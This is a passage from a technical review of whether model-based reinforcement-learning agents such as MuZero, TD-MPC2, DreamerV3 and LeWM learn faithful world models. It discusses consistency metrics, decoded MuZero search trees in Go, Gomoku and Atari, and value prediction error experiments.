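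A consistency loss excludes some, but not all, of the false rules that MuZero's original loss allows. In the corridor with the lamp, it would penalise a network that copies the lamp's colour into the latent state and then never changes it, but not one that ignores the lamp, because both the encoded and the predicted latent states would omit it.

### A definition of a faithful model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, turned the comparison into a definition and a score. They consider environments without chance events. Let $x_t$ be the true state at time $t$, such as the position and velocity of a cart and its pole. A latent world model is faithful if it meets two conditions for every starting state and every sequence of actions:

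1. Dynamics equivariance: $g(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}$. Encoding the present and then predicting gives the same latent state as letting the real environment take its step and encoding the result.
2. State sufficiency: if $z_t = z'_{t'}$, then $x_t = x'_{t'}$, where the primes mark a second trajectory. Two different true states never share a latent state.

The conditions apply only after the encoder has processed a minimum number of steps, since it can't determine a velocity from a single image. In the corridor, the network that never changes the lamp's colour fails the first condition, and the network that ignores the lamp fails the second.

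A model that meets both conditions has achieved transition recovery, but the definition is stricter in one respect, because a network with separate codes for encoded and unrolled states would fail the first condition even if both codes were accurate.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measure the first condition with latent rollout consistency, or LRC. They record many episodes, unroll the model once from the start of each, and compare the two latent states at step $H$:

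$$\text{LRC}(H) = R^2(z_H, \hat z_H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \hat z_{e,H} \rVert^2}{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \bar z_H \rVert^2}$$

Here $e$ runs over the episodes and $\bar z_H$ is the average encoded state at step $H$. (They calculate $R^2$ for each coordinate and weight it by the coordinate's variance, which gives the same result.) A score of 100% means perfect prediction, and 0% means the model does no better than always predicting $\bar z_H$. If the squared errors add up to a fifth of the total squared deviation from $\bar z_H$, the score is 80%.

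*Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) instead divides the distance by the average distance between the latent states of unrelated situations. A result of 1 means that the predicted state is as far from the encoded state as an unrelated state would be on average.

LRC is not sufficient on its own, because a collapsed model's latent states are also easy to predict. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore check the second condition separately, using probes to read the physical state from the encoded latent state.

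### Perfect decoding with the wrong dynamics

Probes on encoded states can't replace LRC either, as a control experiment without any learned network shows. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner the true simulator for the swing-up version of Cart Pole, in which the pole starts hanging down, and then damaged one part of the system at a time.

One version used the true state as the latent state and added random noise to each predicted transition. Decoding remained perfect however much noise was added, because the noise affected only predicted states and the probes read only encoded ones. LRC and the reward fell together as the noise increased. A second version also scrambled the coordinates with an invertible function. A linear probe did badly even without noise, but a nonlinear probe still read the state perfectly while the dynamics got worse. Testing only whether the state could be decoded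 would therefore have missed the faulty dynamics in both versions.

The third version kept the transitions exact and added noise to the encoder. LRC collapsed because a small error in the first latent state grew as the simulator ran forward. Decoding remained high, and the reward could too. A low LRC can therefore come from a slightly inaccurate encoder even when the rules are perfect, so the source of the error can't be identified from LRC alone.

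In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) separate dynamics errors from encoder and decoder errors for predictions one step ahead. They train a decoder on encoded states, freeze it, and apply it to both the encoded and the predicted version of the next state. Errors in decoding the encoded version come from the encoder or the decoder, and any additional error in decoding the predicted version comes from the dynamics.

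### TD-MPC2, DreamerV3 and LeWM

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three kinds of agent, including DreamerV3 and LeWM. DreamerV3 learns partly by reconstructing its observations. LeWM, the model from *LeWorldModel*, learns to predict the next latent state without using rewards or reconstruction. An extra loss prevents the latent states from collapsing by pushing them toward a Gaussian distribution. A separate planner uses the model after training.

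The third agent, TD-MPC2, is the closest to MuZero. It has an encoder, a latent dynamics function and networks that predict rewards, values and actions, but no decoder (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023, *TD-MPC2*). Like MuZero, it plans by unrolling the dynamics function. An earlier paper on the same line of agents, *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022), names EfficientZero as the most similar method in how it learns its model.

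TD-MPC2 differs from MuZero in three ways that matter here:

- Its actions are continuous quantities, such as the force on a cart, so it doesn't build a tree of separate moves. It samples many short action sequences, unrolls each one, adds up the predicted rewards and a final value, and shifts its sampling towards the best sequences. After several rounds, it carries out the first action and plans again.
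- Its policy network learns to choose actions with a high predicted value. MuZero's learns to imitate the visit counts of the search.
- Its loss includes a consistency term, which the original MuZero lacks.

A low LRC is stronger evidence of model error in TD-MPC2 than in MuZero. TD-MPC2's consistency term directly trains predicted latent states to match encoded ones, so a remaining gap more probably reflects errors in the encoder or the dynamics. MuZero's predicted and encoded states could differ simply because it uses a different code for each.

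### High reward with poor consistency

The three tasks were swinging up and balancing a pendulum, the Cart Pole swing-up, and Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. The researchers trained two versions of each agent, one on the true physical state and the other on camera images. They measured LRC on 1,000 episodes of random actions, chosen to cover many situations.

The agents that trained on rewards, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, could solve the tasks from images although their unrolled latent states soon departed from the encoded ones. These are the LRC scores for Cart Pole after ten steps, in percent:

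| Agent | From states | From pixels | From pixels, with velocity supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4 | 29.6 | 80.8 |
| DreamerV3 | 95.2 | 63.8 | 37.9 |
| LeWM | 100.0 | 96.7 | 99.6 |

The last column shows results from a test of one explanation for the gap between states and pixels. A still image doesn't show how fast the pole is moving, so the agent has to infer velocities from successive frames, and velocities were harder to read with probes than positions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained new agents whose encoder also received the true velocities, though the dynamics function did not receive them while unrolling. This closed most of the gap for TD-MPC2 at ten steps but hardly changed its reward. DreamerV3 got worse, possibly because its encoder had the velocities and the part that predicts ahead did not.

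The contrast is sharper over more steps. A TD-MPC2 agent that received a single frame and the velocities had an LRC of 79.5% after ten steps but 5.0% after thirty. It still earned a reward of 865, close to the 878 of the agent that trained on true states.

LeWM had the opposite problem. Given pixels, it predicted its own latent states well but earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when given true states. Swinging up the pole takes more than thirty steps, so accurate predictions over thirty steps may not be enough to plan the whole manoeuvre. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also passed the true state through invertible layers, which scramble it without losing information, before giving it to LeWM. LeWM solved the task with one layer but failed with two or three.

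According to the paper's abstract, none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. This is too strong for the version of LeWM trained on true states, which solved Cart Pole with an LRC of 99.9% after thirty steps. The claim fits much better for the reward-trained agents that learned from images.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider repeated the measurements on episodes from each agent's own controller, to address the objection that random actions take the agents into situations they never meet in normal play. Agents with high reward still tended to have low LRC, and LRC was equal to or lower than it was under random actions in every case except LeWM on Reacher from pixels. They also decoded the unrolled latent states and compared them with the simulator. This comparison ranked the models in a similar order to LRC (a rank correlation of 0.81).

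Cheung and He also found that more accurate prediction did not always improve planning when they trained LeWM further. On a block-pushing task, the first extra round of training reduced one-step prediction error by 32% and raised planning success by 4.4 percentage points. Across the 15 later checkpoints, error fell further but had practically no correlation with success (r = −0.010). Each evaluation covered only 50 attempts, so it could have missed improvements of a few points.

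### Planning without the reward, value and policy networks

If the dynamics are poor, something else must account for the high rewards. TD-MPC2 normally plans only three steps ahead and uses its value network to estimate the rewards after that. Its policy network also supplies actions to try. These two networks might be good enough to make up for errors in the dynamics model.

To test this, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider froze TD-MPC2's encoder and dynamics function and removed the reward, value and policy networks. A new planner unrolled the dynamics, used a probe to translate each latent state into physical quantities, and searched for actions that would bring those quantities close to a goal, such as an upright pole at rest.

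In the two swing-up tasks, this planner did little better than random actions when it looked ahead ten steps or fewer. With horizons of 20 to 50 steps, it reached a reward of about 900 using models trained on true states, matching the complete agent. With models trained on pixels, it levelled off at about 550 for the pendulum and 400 for Cart Pole, well below the complete agents. Reacher needs only one step of lookahead, and the planner solved it with both kinds of model.

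This is good evidence that the removed networks had been compensating for inaccurate dynamics. It may overstate the inaccuracy, though, because the probe was trained on encoded states and could give wrong results for unrolled states that had drifted away from them.

### Thirty tasks and one large model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also examined a published TD-MPC2 model with 317 million parameters, which had learned 30 control tasks from true states. Across the tasks, reward did not correlate significantly with LRC after 30 steps (Spearman's ρ = −0.11, p = 0.56). In most tasks with a two-legged walker, the agent earned close to the maximum reward with an LRC near zero.

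Predicting the state of a walking body thirty steps ahead is very difficult, and consistency was generally lower in tasks with more state variables. An agent that plans three steps ahead doesn't need an accurate prediction of the thirtieth, so its model may still be accurate over the steps it uses for planning. But the result does show that a high score isn't enough to infer that the model has learned accurate long-range dynamics.

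Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call their results "controlled counterexamples" to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model. They leave open whether the findings extend beyond their three main tasks, which are simple, deterministic and continuous, to environments that are random, partly hidden, discrete or much larger. Go and chess are discrete, and the study included no board games or MuZero agents.

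### Prediction or memory

An unrolled path can also match the encoded one for a while because the network has memorised similar episodes. In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared TD-MPC2 on the pendulum task with a simple memoriser that finds the most similar stored observation and replays what followed it. They trained 35 models in seven configurations and scored the shape of each predicted path, ignoring differences in timing. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction of no movement scores 0.

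After ten steps, TD-MPC2 with standard settings scored 0.58 and the memoriser 0.28. Six of the seven configurations beat the memoriser by a statistically significant margin. After five steps only two did, and after 25 steps none did significantly better than predicting no movement. For comparison, Francisco and colleagues altered the strength of gravity, damping and control in the true simulator. After ten steps, the simulator with the largest alterations they tried scored about as well as TD-MPC2.

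They then changed the latent state directly, to represent a different physical state, and compared the change in the model's predictions with the change in the simulator. A model that did not respond at all would have an error of 1. With standard settings, the average error was 1.00 after five steps, 1.61 after ten and 2.09 after 25. These interventions used pendulum speeds outside the range of the training data and a linear map from latent states to observations. The errors may therefore be smaller for familiar speeds or with a nonlinear map.

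## Decoding MuZero's search tree in Go, Gomoku and Atari

A decoder can show what a model got wrong, because its output can be compared with the real board or screen. Comparing predicted latent states with encoded ones can show only that the model has drifted. Guei, Ju and colleagues made the most direct attempt so far to see what MuZero predicts while it plans. In *Interpreting the Learned Model in MuZero Planning* (2024), they used decoders to look at the positions inside MuZero's search tree. They extended the study in 2025 and retitled it *Demystifying MuZero Planning*.

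### Five small networks with decoders

Guei and colleagues trained a separate network for each of five games: Go on a 9 × 9 board, Gomoku on a 15 × 15 board, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Each network has a decoder $d$ whose layers mirror those of the representation function in reverse order. In Go, the input is 18 binary planes. Sixteen mark each player's stones over the last eight turns, and two show whose turn it is. The decoder has to reproduce all 18. In Gomoku, the input is four planes, two for the stones and two for the turn. In Atari, the input covers the last eight frames, and the decoder reconstructs the latest one.

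The decoder trains together with the rest of the network, on the loss

$$L = L_\mu + \lambda_d \sum_{k=0}^{5} \ell^{d}\big(o_{t+k},\, d(s^k)\big) + \lambda_c L_c$$

Here $L_\mu$ is MuZero's usual loss, and $L_c$ is a consistency loss like EfficientZero's. The middle term compares each real observation with the decoder's reconstruction of it, at the current position and the five unrolled steps after it. The weights are $\lambda_d = 1$ and $\lambda_c = 0$ in the board games, and $\lambda_d = 25$ and $\lambda_c = 1$ in Atari.

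The networks are small, with three residual blocks for board games and two for Atari, compared with 16 in the original MuZero. They trained for 60,000 steps on batches of 512 positions, about 1.5% of the data used in the original board-game runs. During training, each search ran only 16 simulations in board games and 18 in Atari.

With so few simulations, ordinary MuZero might not learn well. Its search is only sure to improve the policy if it tries every action at the root, according to *MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023), which describes the study's training framework. Guei and colleagues therefore used Gumbel MuZero, a variant that guarantees an improvement even with few simulations. It samples some candidate moves at the root and drops the weaker half after each round of search.

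To see whether the decoder affected play, Guei and colleagues also trained a network without one for each game:

| Game | Measure | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Elo rating | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | Elo rating | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | Average score | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman | Average score | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | Average score | 19.7 | 20.1 |

The Elo ratings come from 200 games between the two versions, where the network that has no decoder is fixed at 1,000. A lead of 89 points corresponds to winning about 62% of the games. When Guei and colleagues later trained Go networks with other loss weights, the ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131, so an 89-point gap may mean little. They conclude that the decoder has no significant overall effect on play.

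The study aims to explain how MuZero reaches superhuman strength with an inaccurate model, but not all of its networks are superhuman. Ye and colleagues list human scores of 30.5 in Breakout, 14.6 in Pong and 6,952 in Ms. Pacman, so the Ms. Pacman network scores well below the human level. Guei and colleagues tested the board-game networks only against each other.

### Redrawing real positions

Many of the results concern blurry stones, which indicate that the decoder can't determine from the latent state what to draw. Suppose a latent state gives even odds that a point holds a stone. If the decoder outputs 0 or 1, it is completely wrong half the time, for an average squared error of 0.5. An output of 0.5 has a squared error of only 0.25, so training favours a half-visible stone.

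In the simplest test, Guei and colleagues ran the representation function on real positions and decoded the result, without any prediction. For positions from the end of training, the decoder drew the stones correctly in both board games. In Atari, it got most outlines right but left out the ball in Breakout and blurred the ghosts that chase the player in Ms. Pacman.

Positions from the start of training, when the networks had barely learned to play, were decoded less accurately. The decoded boards showed blurry stones on empty points, and in Atari, bricks, ghosts and balls were blurred or missing. These positions were all legal, since they came from real games. So even state recovery was reliable only for the kind of position that usually comes up when the trained network plays.

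A decoder can also miss something the network represents. The Breakout agent averaged 359 points, which takes many successful returns of the ball. It chooses its moves entirely from latent states, so those states must encode the ball's position in some form. But the ball covers only a few of the image's 9,216 pixels, so a decoder can leave it out with very little increase in error.

### Unrolling whole games

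Guei and colleagues then decoded latent states that the dynamics function had predicted 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards stayed accurate for a few steps but were blurry by the twentieth. Prediction did not cause all of the error in Gomoku, since boards decoded from encodings of actual positions also showed a few false, blurry stones. In Atari, the errors were larger and grew with each step, especially for small moving objects and the score display.

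To measure the errors, they took 500 games from the end of training and 500 from the start. For each moment in a game, they compared the fresh encoding of the real position with two predictions, one unrolled from five steps earlier and one unrolled all the way from the start of the game. They used five measures:

- the squared error between the decoded observation and the real one;
- the cosine similarity between the predicted latent state and the encoded one;
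- the cross-entropy between the policies read from those two states;
- the squared error between the values read from them;
- in Atari, the squared error between the predicted and the real reward.

Only the first and last of these compare the model with the real game. The policy and value errors measure how much the network's outputs for a predicted position differ from its outputs for the real one, which may themselves be wrong.

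For Go games from the end of training, the plotted observation error reaches about 0.008, even for boards unrolled from the first move. The decoder outputs 1,458 numbers, so this is equivalent to about 12 completely wrong entries. A single stone can appear in eight of the planes, so the whole error could come from one or two stones. For games from the start of training, the scale goes up to 0.1, equivalent to about 146 completely wrong entries.

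In Go, the match between predicted and encoded latent states was much weaker than the match between boards. The plotted similarities are close to −0.57. Their sign appears to be reversed, so that lower is better and a perfect match would be −1. The board-game networks had no consistency loss to align the two kinds of state, but their decoder was trained on both, so it could learn to decode both.

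In Go and Gomoku, the errors also alternated from move to move and were larger for the second player. In Pong, errors in value and reward spiked at regular intervals because the model predicted points at the wrong moments. It had partly learned the scoring rule, since it could correctly predict that a point was coming even when it got the timing wrong.

Guei and colleagues also used principal component analysis to draw whole games as paths. In Go and Gomoku, the path of boards unrolled from the first move stayed close to the path of the real boards, despite some mistakes. In Atari, only predictions made from five steps earlier stayed close. Longer predictions went beyond the five steps for which the model was unrolled in training. Guei and colleagues conclude from the board-game result that the dynamics network "effectively learns the game rules".

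The plots are weak evidence for that conclusion. They show only the main differences between boards, so one misplaced stone may barely change the plotted path. Gomoku also has a very simple transition rule, because stones never move or leave the board. If the action is encoded as a plane with one point marked, as in the original MuZero, the dynamics function only has to add that point to the right player's stones.

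Go is a harder test because surrounded stones come off the board. A model that added stones correctly but never removed any would be right on every move without a capture, and its path might still look close to the real one. Guei and colleagues don't report the error on capturing moves separately, so their averages don't show how well the model learned the capture rule.

### Inside a decoded Gomoku tree

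The study's most revealing part is a Gomoku search tree with a decoded board at every node. Guei and colleagues show ten nodes, labelled R (the root) and A to I. A node's prior is for the move that leads to it, and its value is from Black's point of view.

| Node | What happened | Decoded board | Prior | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | Current position | Sharp | – | 0.8491 |
| A | Legal move | Sharp | 0.1141 | 0.9621 |
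| B | Legal move | Sharp | 0.6989 | 0.9921 |
| D | Legal move | Sharp | 0.9722 | 0.9531 |
| E | Legal move | Sharp | 0.8179 | 0.9708 |
| C | Stone on an occupied point | Blurry | 0.0005 | 0.9130 |
| F | White makes five in a row after Black has won | Blurry | 0.0068 | 0.9952 |
| G | Move after the end of the game | Blurry | 0.0100 | 0.9921 |
| H | Move after the end of the game | Blurry | 0.0069 | 0.9945 |
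| I | Move after the end of the game | Blurry | 0.0048 | 0.9950 |

Nodes A, B, D and E are good evidence about placement, because each decoded board shows the new stone in the right place and the old stones where they were. The dynamics function must have passed on enough information to reconstruct those boards, so it satisfies transition recovery for these four moves.

At node C, where a stone lands on an occupied point, the decoded board is blurry. Guei and colleagues interpret the blur as a sign that MuZero is unfamiliar with such positions. This is safer than concluding that the model knows the move is illegal, because the decoder also blurred legal positions from early in training. The rules also don't define a next board after an illegal move, so the decoder never had a correct picture to learn, and its output would be arbitrary whether or not the network knew the rule.

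The tree also can't separate the two explanations, because every legal move in it has a prior of at least 0.11 and every illegal one has a prior of 0.01 or less. Sharp boards therefore go with likely moves as closely as with legal ones. A legal but terrible move with a prior of 0.0005 would help to tell the explanations apart. If its board were as blurry as node C's, legality would not explain the blur.

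The value at node C doesn't mark the move as illegal either, since 0.9130 lies between the root's value and those of the legal moves. The occupied point's prior is low, about a ninth of the 0.0044 that a uniform policy would give each of the 225 points, but a legal blunder can have an equally low prior.

The priors after the end of the game, by contrast, range from 0.0048 to 0.0100, close to the even spread or a little above it. This is roughly what one would expect from a policy that had learned neither to prefer some moves after the end nor to avoid them all.

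### Playing on after five in a row

Nodes F to I exist because nothing in MuZero's search stops it at the end of a game. Guei and colleagues counted such nodes in Gomoku trees of 16 to 1,600 simulations. Their share grew as the real game neared its end and as the tree got larger. Guei and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of valid moves, but their Gomoku games typically lasted 30 to 40 moves on a board of 225 points, which left most points empty. A likelier reason is that the most promising lines had already reached five in a row and the search kept extending them.

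These nodes could do a lot of damage if their values were arbitrary. To check, Guei and colleagues took 500 games from the end of training, unrolled each from its first move to its last, and continued for another 100 steps. They compared the predicted values with the real result. The values remained accurate for about 10 steps past the end and then became much worse. (For scale, always predicting a draw would give a squared error of 1.)

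So the model retains the result of a finished game for a while, as one would expect if it treated the end as a state that no move can leave. Node F seems to be stronger evidence of this. White completes five in a row there, but the value still strongly favours Black, who did so first. If the network had only learned that five in a row is good for the player who has it, White's line should have lowered the value.

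However, the value at node F could have stayed high simply because nothing overwrote it. The decoded board is blurry, so the latent state may never have properly encoded White's fifth stone. The loss of accuracy after 10 steps also counts against the network having learned a general rule about endings, since a finished game stays finished however many moves follow. The network has something closer to a fading memory of the winner, which is enough for a search that rarely goes far past the end of the game.

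### Misplaced stones in a ko

One result suggests how the model handles a rarer rule, which concerns a position in Go called a ko. In a ko, the players could take turns capturing a single stone and repeat the same two boards forever. The rule forbids the immediate recapture that would restore the earlier board. To obey it, a player has to know which capture just happened, which the arrangement of stones alone may not show.

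*Demystifying MuZero Planning* compares Go networks with decoder weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. All of them produced clear boards, but with weights below 1, the decoder misplaced stones in a ko in the top-left corner. These boards were decoded from fresh encodings of the real position, so the dynamics function did not cause the errors. Either the representation function lost information about stones in its input, or the decoder failed to recover it.

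If the latent state confuses the two sides of a ko, the search can't determine which recapture is forbidden. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one position and a smaller weight also slows the decoder's learning, so the fault may lie entirely in the decoder. Guei and colleagues did not test whether the policy avoided forbidden recaptures or how the dynamics function handled them. The example suggests that average accuracy is a poor guide to rare rules, because a network can decode nearly every stone correctly and still fail in the one place where the rule applies.

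### How the search copes with errors

If unrolled positions and values become less accurate, larger trees might be expected to make play worse. Guei and colleagues argue that averaging protects the search, since it judges a move by the mean of all the values below it. They measured the effect along recorded games by comparing two averages over $N$ steps:

$$\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} v_{t+n-1} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} v^{(n)}_{t+n-1}\right)^{2}$$

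Here $v$ is the value of a freshly encoded position and $v^{(n)}$ is the value after $n$ unrolled steps. The experiments used $N = 1$, 15 and 30. In the board games, these values of $N$ match the average depth of search trees with 1, 400 and more than 10,000 simulations.

In Go and Gomoku, the error was much lower when averaged over 15 or 30 steps than for a single step, because the model's overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled. For example, errors of +0.3, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.2 average to zero, although every value is wrong. In Pong, the errors were small but mostly in the same direction, so averaging made no difference.

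The 2025 version adds a theoretical argument. Each visit to a move returns its true value plus an error, so the average is the true value plus the mean error. If the mean error shrinks to zero as visits accumulate, the standard proof that tree search finds the best move still holds. The argument assumes that the mean error shrinks, based on the plots for Go and Gomoku.

If a model had learned a false rule, its errors would probably not cancel. For example, a model that never removed captured stones would overrate the player who should have lost them. It would do this in every line with a capture, so averaging those lines would preserve the mistake. The cancellation in Go is therefore mild evidence against large, consistent mistakes of this kind. But this evidence covers only moves from real games, and a search tree also contains moves that nobody played.

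Guei and colleagues also measured playing strength with up to about 10,000 simulations per move. More simulations kept improving play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong, because the agent already had a nearly perfect score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse beyond a few thousand simulations. The 2024 version of the paper attributes this decline to accumulated value errors, while the 2025 version calls them only a possible cause.

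The improvement in the board games suggests that their models remain useful deep in the tree. But the policy prior keeps even a large search among moves the network already favours, so this tests the model less severely than a search with a uniform prior would.

### The decoder helped to train the model

The most serious objection to the study is that the decoder was trained together with the rest of the network. The error signal from the decoder loss passes back into the dynamics and representation functions at each of the five unrolled steps. The network was therefore trained directly on how boards change, unlike an ordinary MuZero.

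For example, in the corridor with the lamp, plain MuZero may ignore the lamp, but training a decoder to draw it would force the network to track its colour. A researcher would then find a model that switches the lamp correctly and might conclude that MuZero had learned the rule on its own, when it had learned it because of the decoder.

In the Breakout results in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, the quality of the decoded screens was only weakly related to how well the agent played. The screens were mostly wrong with decoder weights of 1 and 15 and much better with weights of 25 and 35, but the scores, which ranged from 331 to 384, showed no such trend. With the consistency loss on, for example, the network with a weight of 15 scored 382 and the one with a weight of 25 scored 359. Better training of the decoder may explain part of the difference in the screens, but good play did not depend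 on readable screens. For their main analysis, Guei and colleagues chose the settings that gave clear screens.

Decoding worked better in Go, where even a decoder weight of 0.1 gave clear boards, apart from the ko. MuZero's own loss may already put most of the board into the latent state, since nearly every stone can matter in Go. Or a board of 81 points may be so easy to store that a small decoder weight is enough. The study doesn't include a Go network trained with a decoder weight of zero and a separately trained decoder, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

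An earlier paper, *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), added a reconstruction loss to MuZero in two pixel-based games and three control tasks. The model's predictions matched the environment more closely, but performance stayed about the same. Equal playing strength with and without a decoder is therefore no evidence that the two networks' models are equally accurate.

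### Decoders for frozen networks

A simple way to meet the objection is to finish training the agent, freeze its weights and only then train a decoder. The decoder can still miss information in the agent's model, but training it can no longer add any. This is now common practice for other kinds of world model, including those in *H-JEPA* (2026) and *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026). The second paper also keeps whole episodes out of the decoder's training data, so that the decoder can't succeed by memorising near-identical frames.

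*DINO-WM* (2024), a world model that uses features from a pre-trained vision network, likewise trains its decoder separately. It performed worse when the decoder's loss reached the predictor. Maes and colleagues found that scenes became easier to decode from LeWM's latent states as training went on, even though no decoder's loss shaped those states. But LeWM, unlike the original MuZero, learns to predict encoded observations.

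The evidence for MuZero itself comes from video games. Ye and colleagues trained decoders on frozen versions of EfficientZero with and without its consistency loss. The decoders reconstructed the current screen well in both cases, but could reconstruct upcoming screens only with the loss. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to a shift between encoded and predicted latent states, so the information about upcoming screens may have been present in a form the decoder couldn't read.

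Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, came closest to testing an unmodified MuZero. They used Procgen, a set of Atari-like games with program-generated levels. They trained a decoder alongside the agent but blocked its error signal from reaching the latent states, so the decoder could not shape them, just as if they were frozen. They compared the decoded screens, at the current step and five steps ahead, with those from a MuZero that did learn from a reconstruction loss.

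In Chaser, the unmodified MuZero retained the character's precise position only for the current step, while the version with the reconstruction loss could predict it over several steps. This extra information apparently didn't help on new levels of Chaser, where both versions had a normalised score of 0.24. In Climber, the other game decoded, the loss raised the score from 0.42 to 0.76.

This supports the joint-training objection, at least for games with complex images. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the reconstruction loss also penalized the worst pixel in each image, which sharpens small details, while the decoder for the unmodified agent used only the average error. The Chaser agents were also weak, and a stronger agent might have had a better model.

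No published study appears to have trained a decoder on a frozen, unmodified MuZero for Go, Gomoku or any other board game, where the case for finding the rules is strongest. Such a test would not need new agents, because Guei and colleagues already trained networks without decoders for all five games, but used them only to compare playing strength.

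## Using planning to test what the model knows

Planning with a world model can also test what it has learned, without any decoding. If the model has learned the rules, a search that uses it should find good play that the agent has never practised. Suppose a noughts-and-crosses agent opened in the centre in every training game. The same rules apply to a game that starts in a corner, so a model that had learned them would let a search find sound moves there too. If the model had learned only what usually follows a centre opening, its wrong predictions would lead the search to poor moves.

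A search's playing strength can be a misleading measure of its model's accuracy. A search may play well with a poor model because the policy prior favors good moves or the value predictions are good, and it may play badly with a perfect model if the value predictions are bad. The clearest experiments therefore run the same search twice, once with the learned model and once with the real rules.

### Longer searches in Go and Atari

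Schrittwieser and colleagues came close to this design when they let MuZero and AlphaZero search for up to ten seconds per move in Go. MuZero played about as well as AlphaZero, although only AlphaZero searched with the real rules. At the search speed used in training, ten seconds is enough for about 80,000 simulations, a hundred times as many as MuZero ran per move in training.

In Atari, scores levelled off at about 100 simulations and then fell slightly. Schrittwieser and colleagues presume this is because the model is less accurate than in Go. They also suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training, in which case even a perfect model would add little. They did not run the Atari searches with a perfect simulator, which could have separated the two explanations.

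In the Go comparison, MuZero and AlphaZero used separately trained networks, so better value predictions in MuZero could have made up for a weaker model. Both searches also followed a policy prior, so they mostly tested the model on moves that the prior favoured.

### Measuring errors in predicted value

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested the model more directly. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft on a pad), and 20 on Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, and none of the agents had a decoder or a consistency loss. They saved each agent's weights at several points in training so they could also compare early models with later ones.

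Their measure is the value prediction error. Take a real state and a sequence of $H$ actions. Carry out the actions in the real environment and add up the discounted rewards $r_k$. Then encode the same state, unroll the dynamics function along the same actions, and add up the rewards $\hat r_k$ that it predicts. The error is the difference between the totals:

$$\left|\,\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_k \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k \hat r_k\,\right|$$

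For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the real rewards are 1, 0 and 1. Their discounted total is $1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81$. If the model predicts 1, 0.5 and 0.5, its discounted total is $1 + 0.45 + 0.405 = 1.855$. The error in the total is only 0.045, although two of the three predicted rewards are off by 0.5.

A small error is therefore weak evidence that the model has the right rules. A large error is strong evidence that something in the model is wrong, because a perfect model would have none. The measure can miss even more errors when applied to a whole policy, because He and colleagues average the signed errors over the action sequences that the policy might choose before taking the absolute value. An overestimate on one sequence can therefore cancel an underestimate on another.

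The measure leaves out the value predictions, so they can't compensate for a bad dynamics function. But it can't be applied unchanged to Go, where MuZero doesn't learn to predict rewards.

### Familiar and unfamiliar actions

He and colleagues first tested each model on its own agent's behaviour policy, which should be the easiest case because that policy produced the training data. Predictions one or a few steps ahead were almost exact. The errors grew steadily up to the longest horizons tested, which were 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. These were the same numbers of steps used to unroll the models in training. The trained models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the behaviour policy.

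He and colleagues next tested the model on unfamiliar actions. For each sampled state, they listed every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, or four in the other two tasks. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them and measured the model's error on each. Less likely sequences had larger errors in all three tasks and throughout training. The pattern seemed to grow stronger as training went on, possibly because the agents' choices became more predictable.

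The model's errors may be larger on unlikely action sequences partly because those sequences are harder to predict, as well as because the agent rarely tries them. In Cart Pole, every step earns the same reward until the pole falls. A good agent's usual actions keep the pole up, so their rewards are trivial to predict. Unlikely actions make it fall, so the model has to predict a change in reward. A model that had learned the physics would still predict that change correctly.

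The third test replaced unlikely actions with better policies. He and colleagues used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models badly misjudged later policies. This matters for planning because a search can't discover a better way of playing if the model assigns the wrong value to that way of playing. The effect was less evident in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for policies to earn different rewards. When He and colleagues extended the horizon to 50 steps in all three tasks, the errors became much larger and the mismatch between stages more pronounced.

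*Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a similar failure in the value networks of TD-MPC2, the control agent that resembles MuZero. When trained without the planner, these networks greatly underestimated the value of a much stronger agent's runs on a simulated dog, and their estimates were almost the same for every run. The errors were much smaller when the agent trained with the planner, probably because planning had led it to try a wider range of actions.

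### Search without the policy prior

He and colleagues then compared planning with the learned model to planning with the real rules. They also compared the agent's policy prior with a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability. A uniform prior makes the search consider actions the agent would normally ignore, so this is the closest test of whether the model supports new play. They also removed the value predictions and estimated the value of each new node by playing random actions inside the model.

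| Task | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, policy prior | Steps unrolled: planning / training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked partly | Beat the prior alone | 16 / 10 |
| Lunar Lander | Failed | Beat the prior alone | 128 / 10 |
| Breakout | Failed | Did not beat the prior alone | 32 / 5 |

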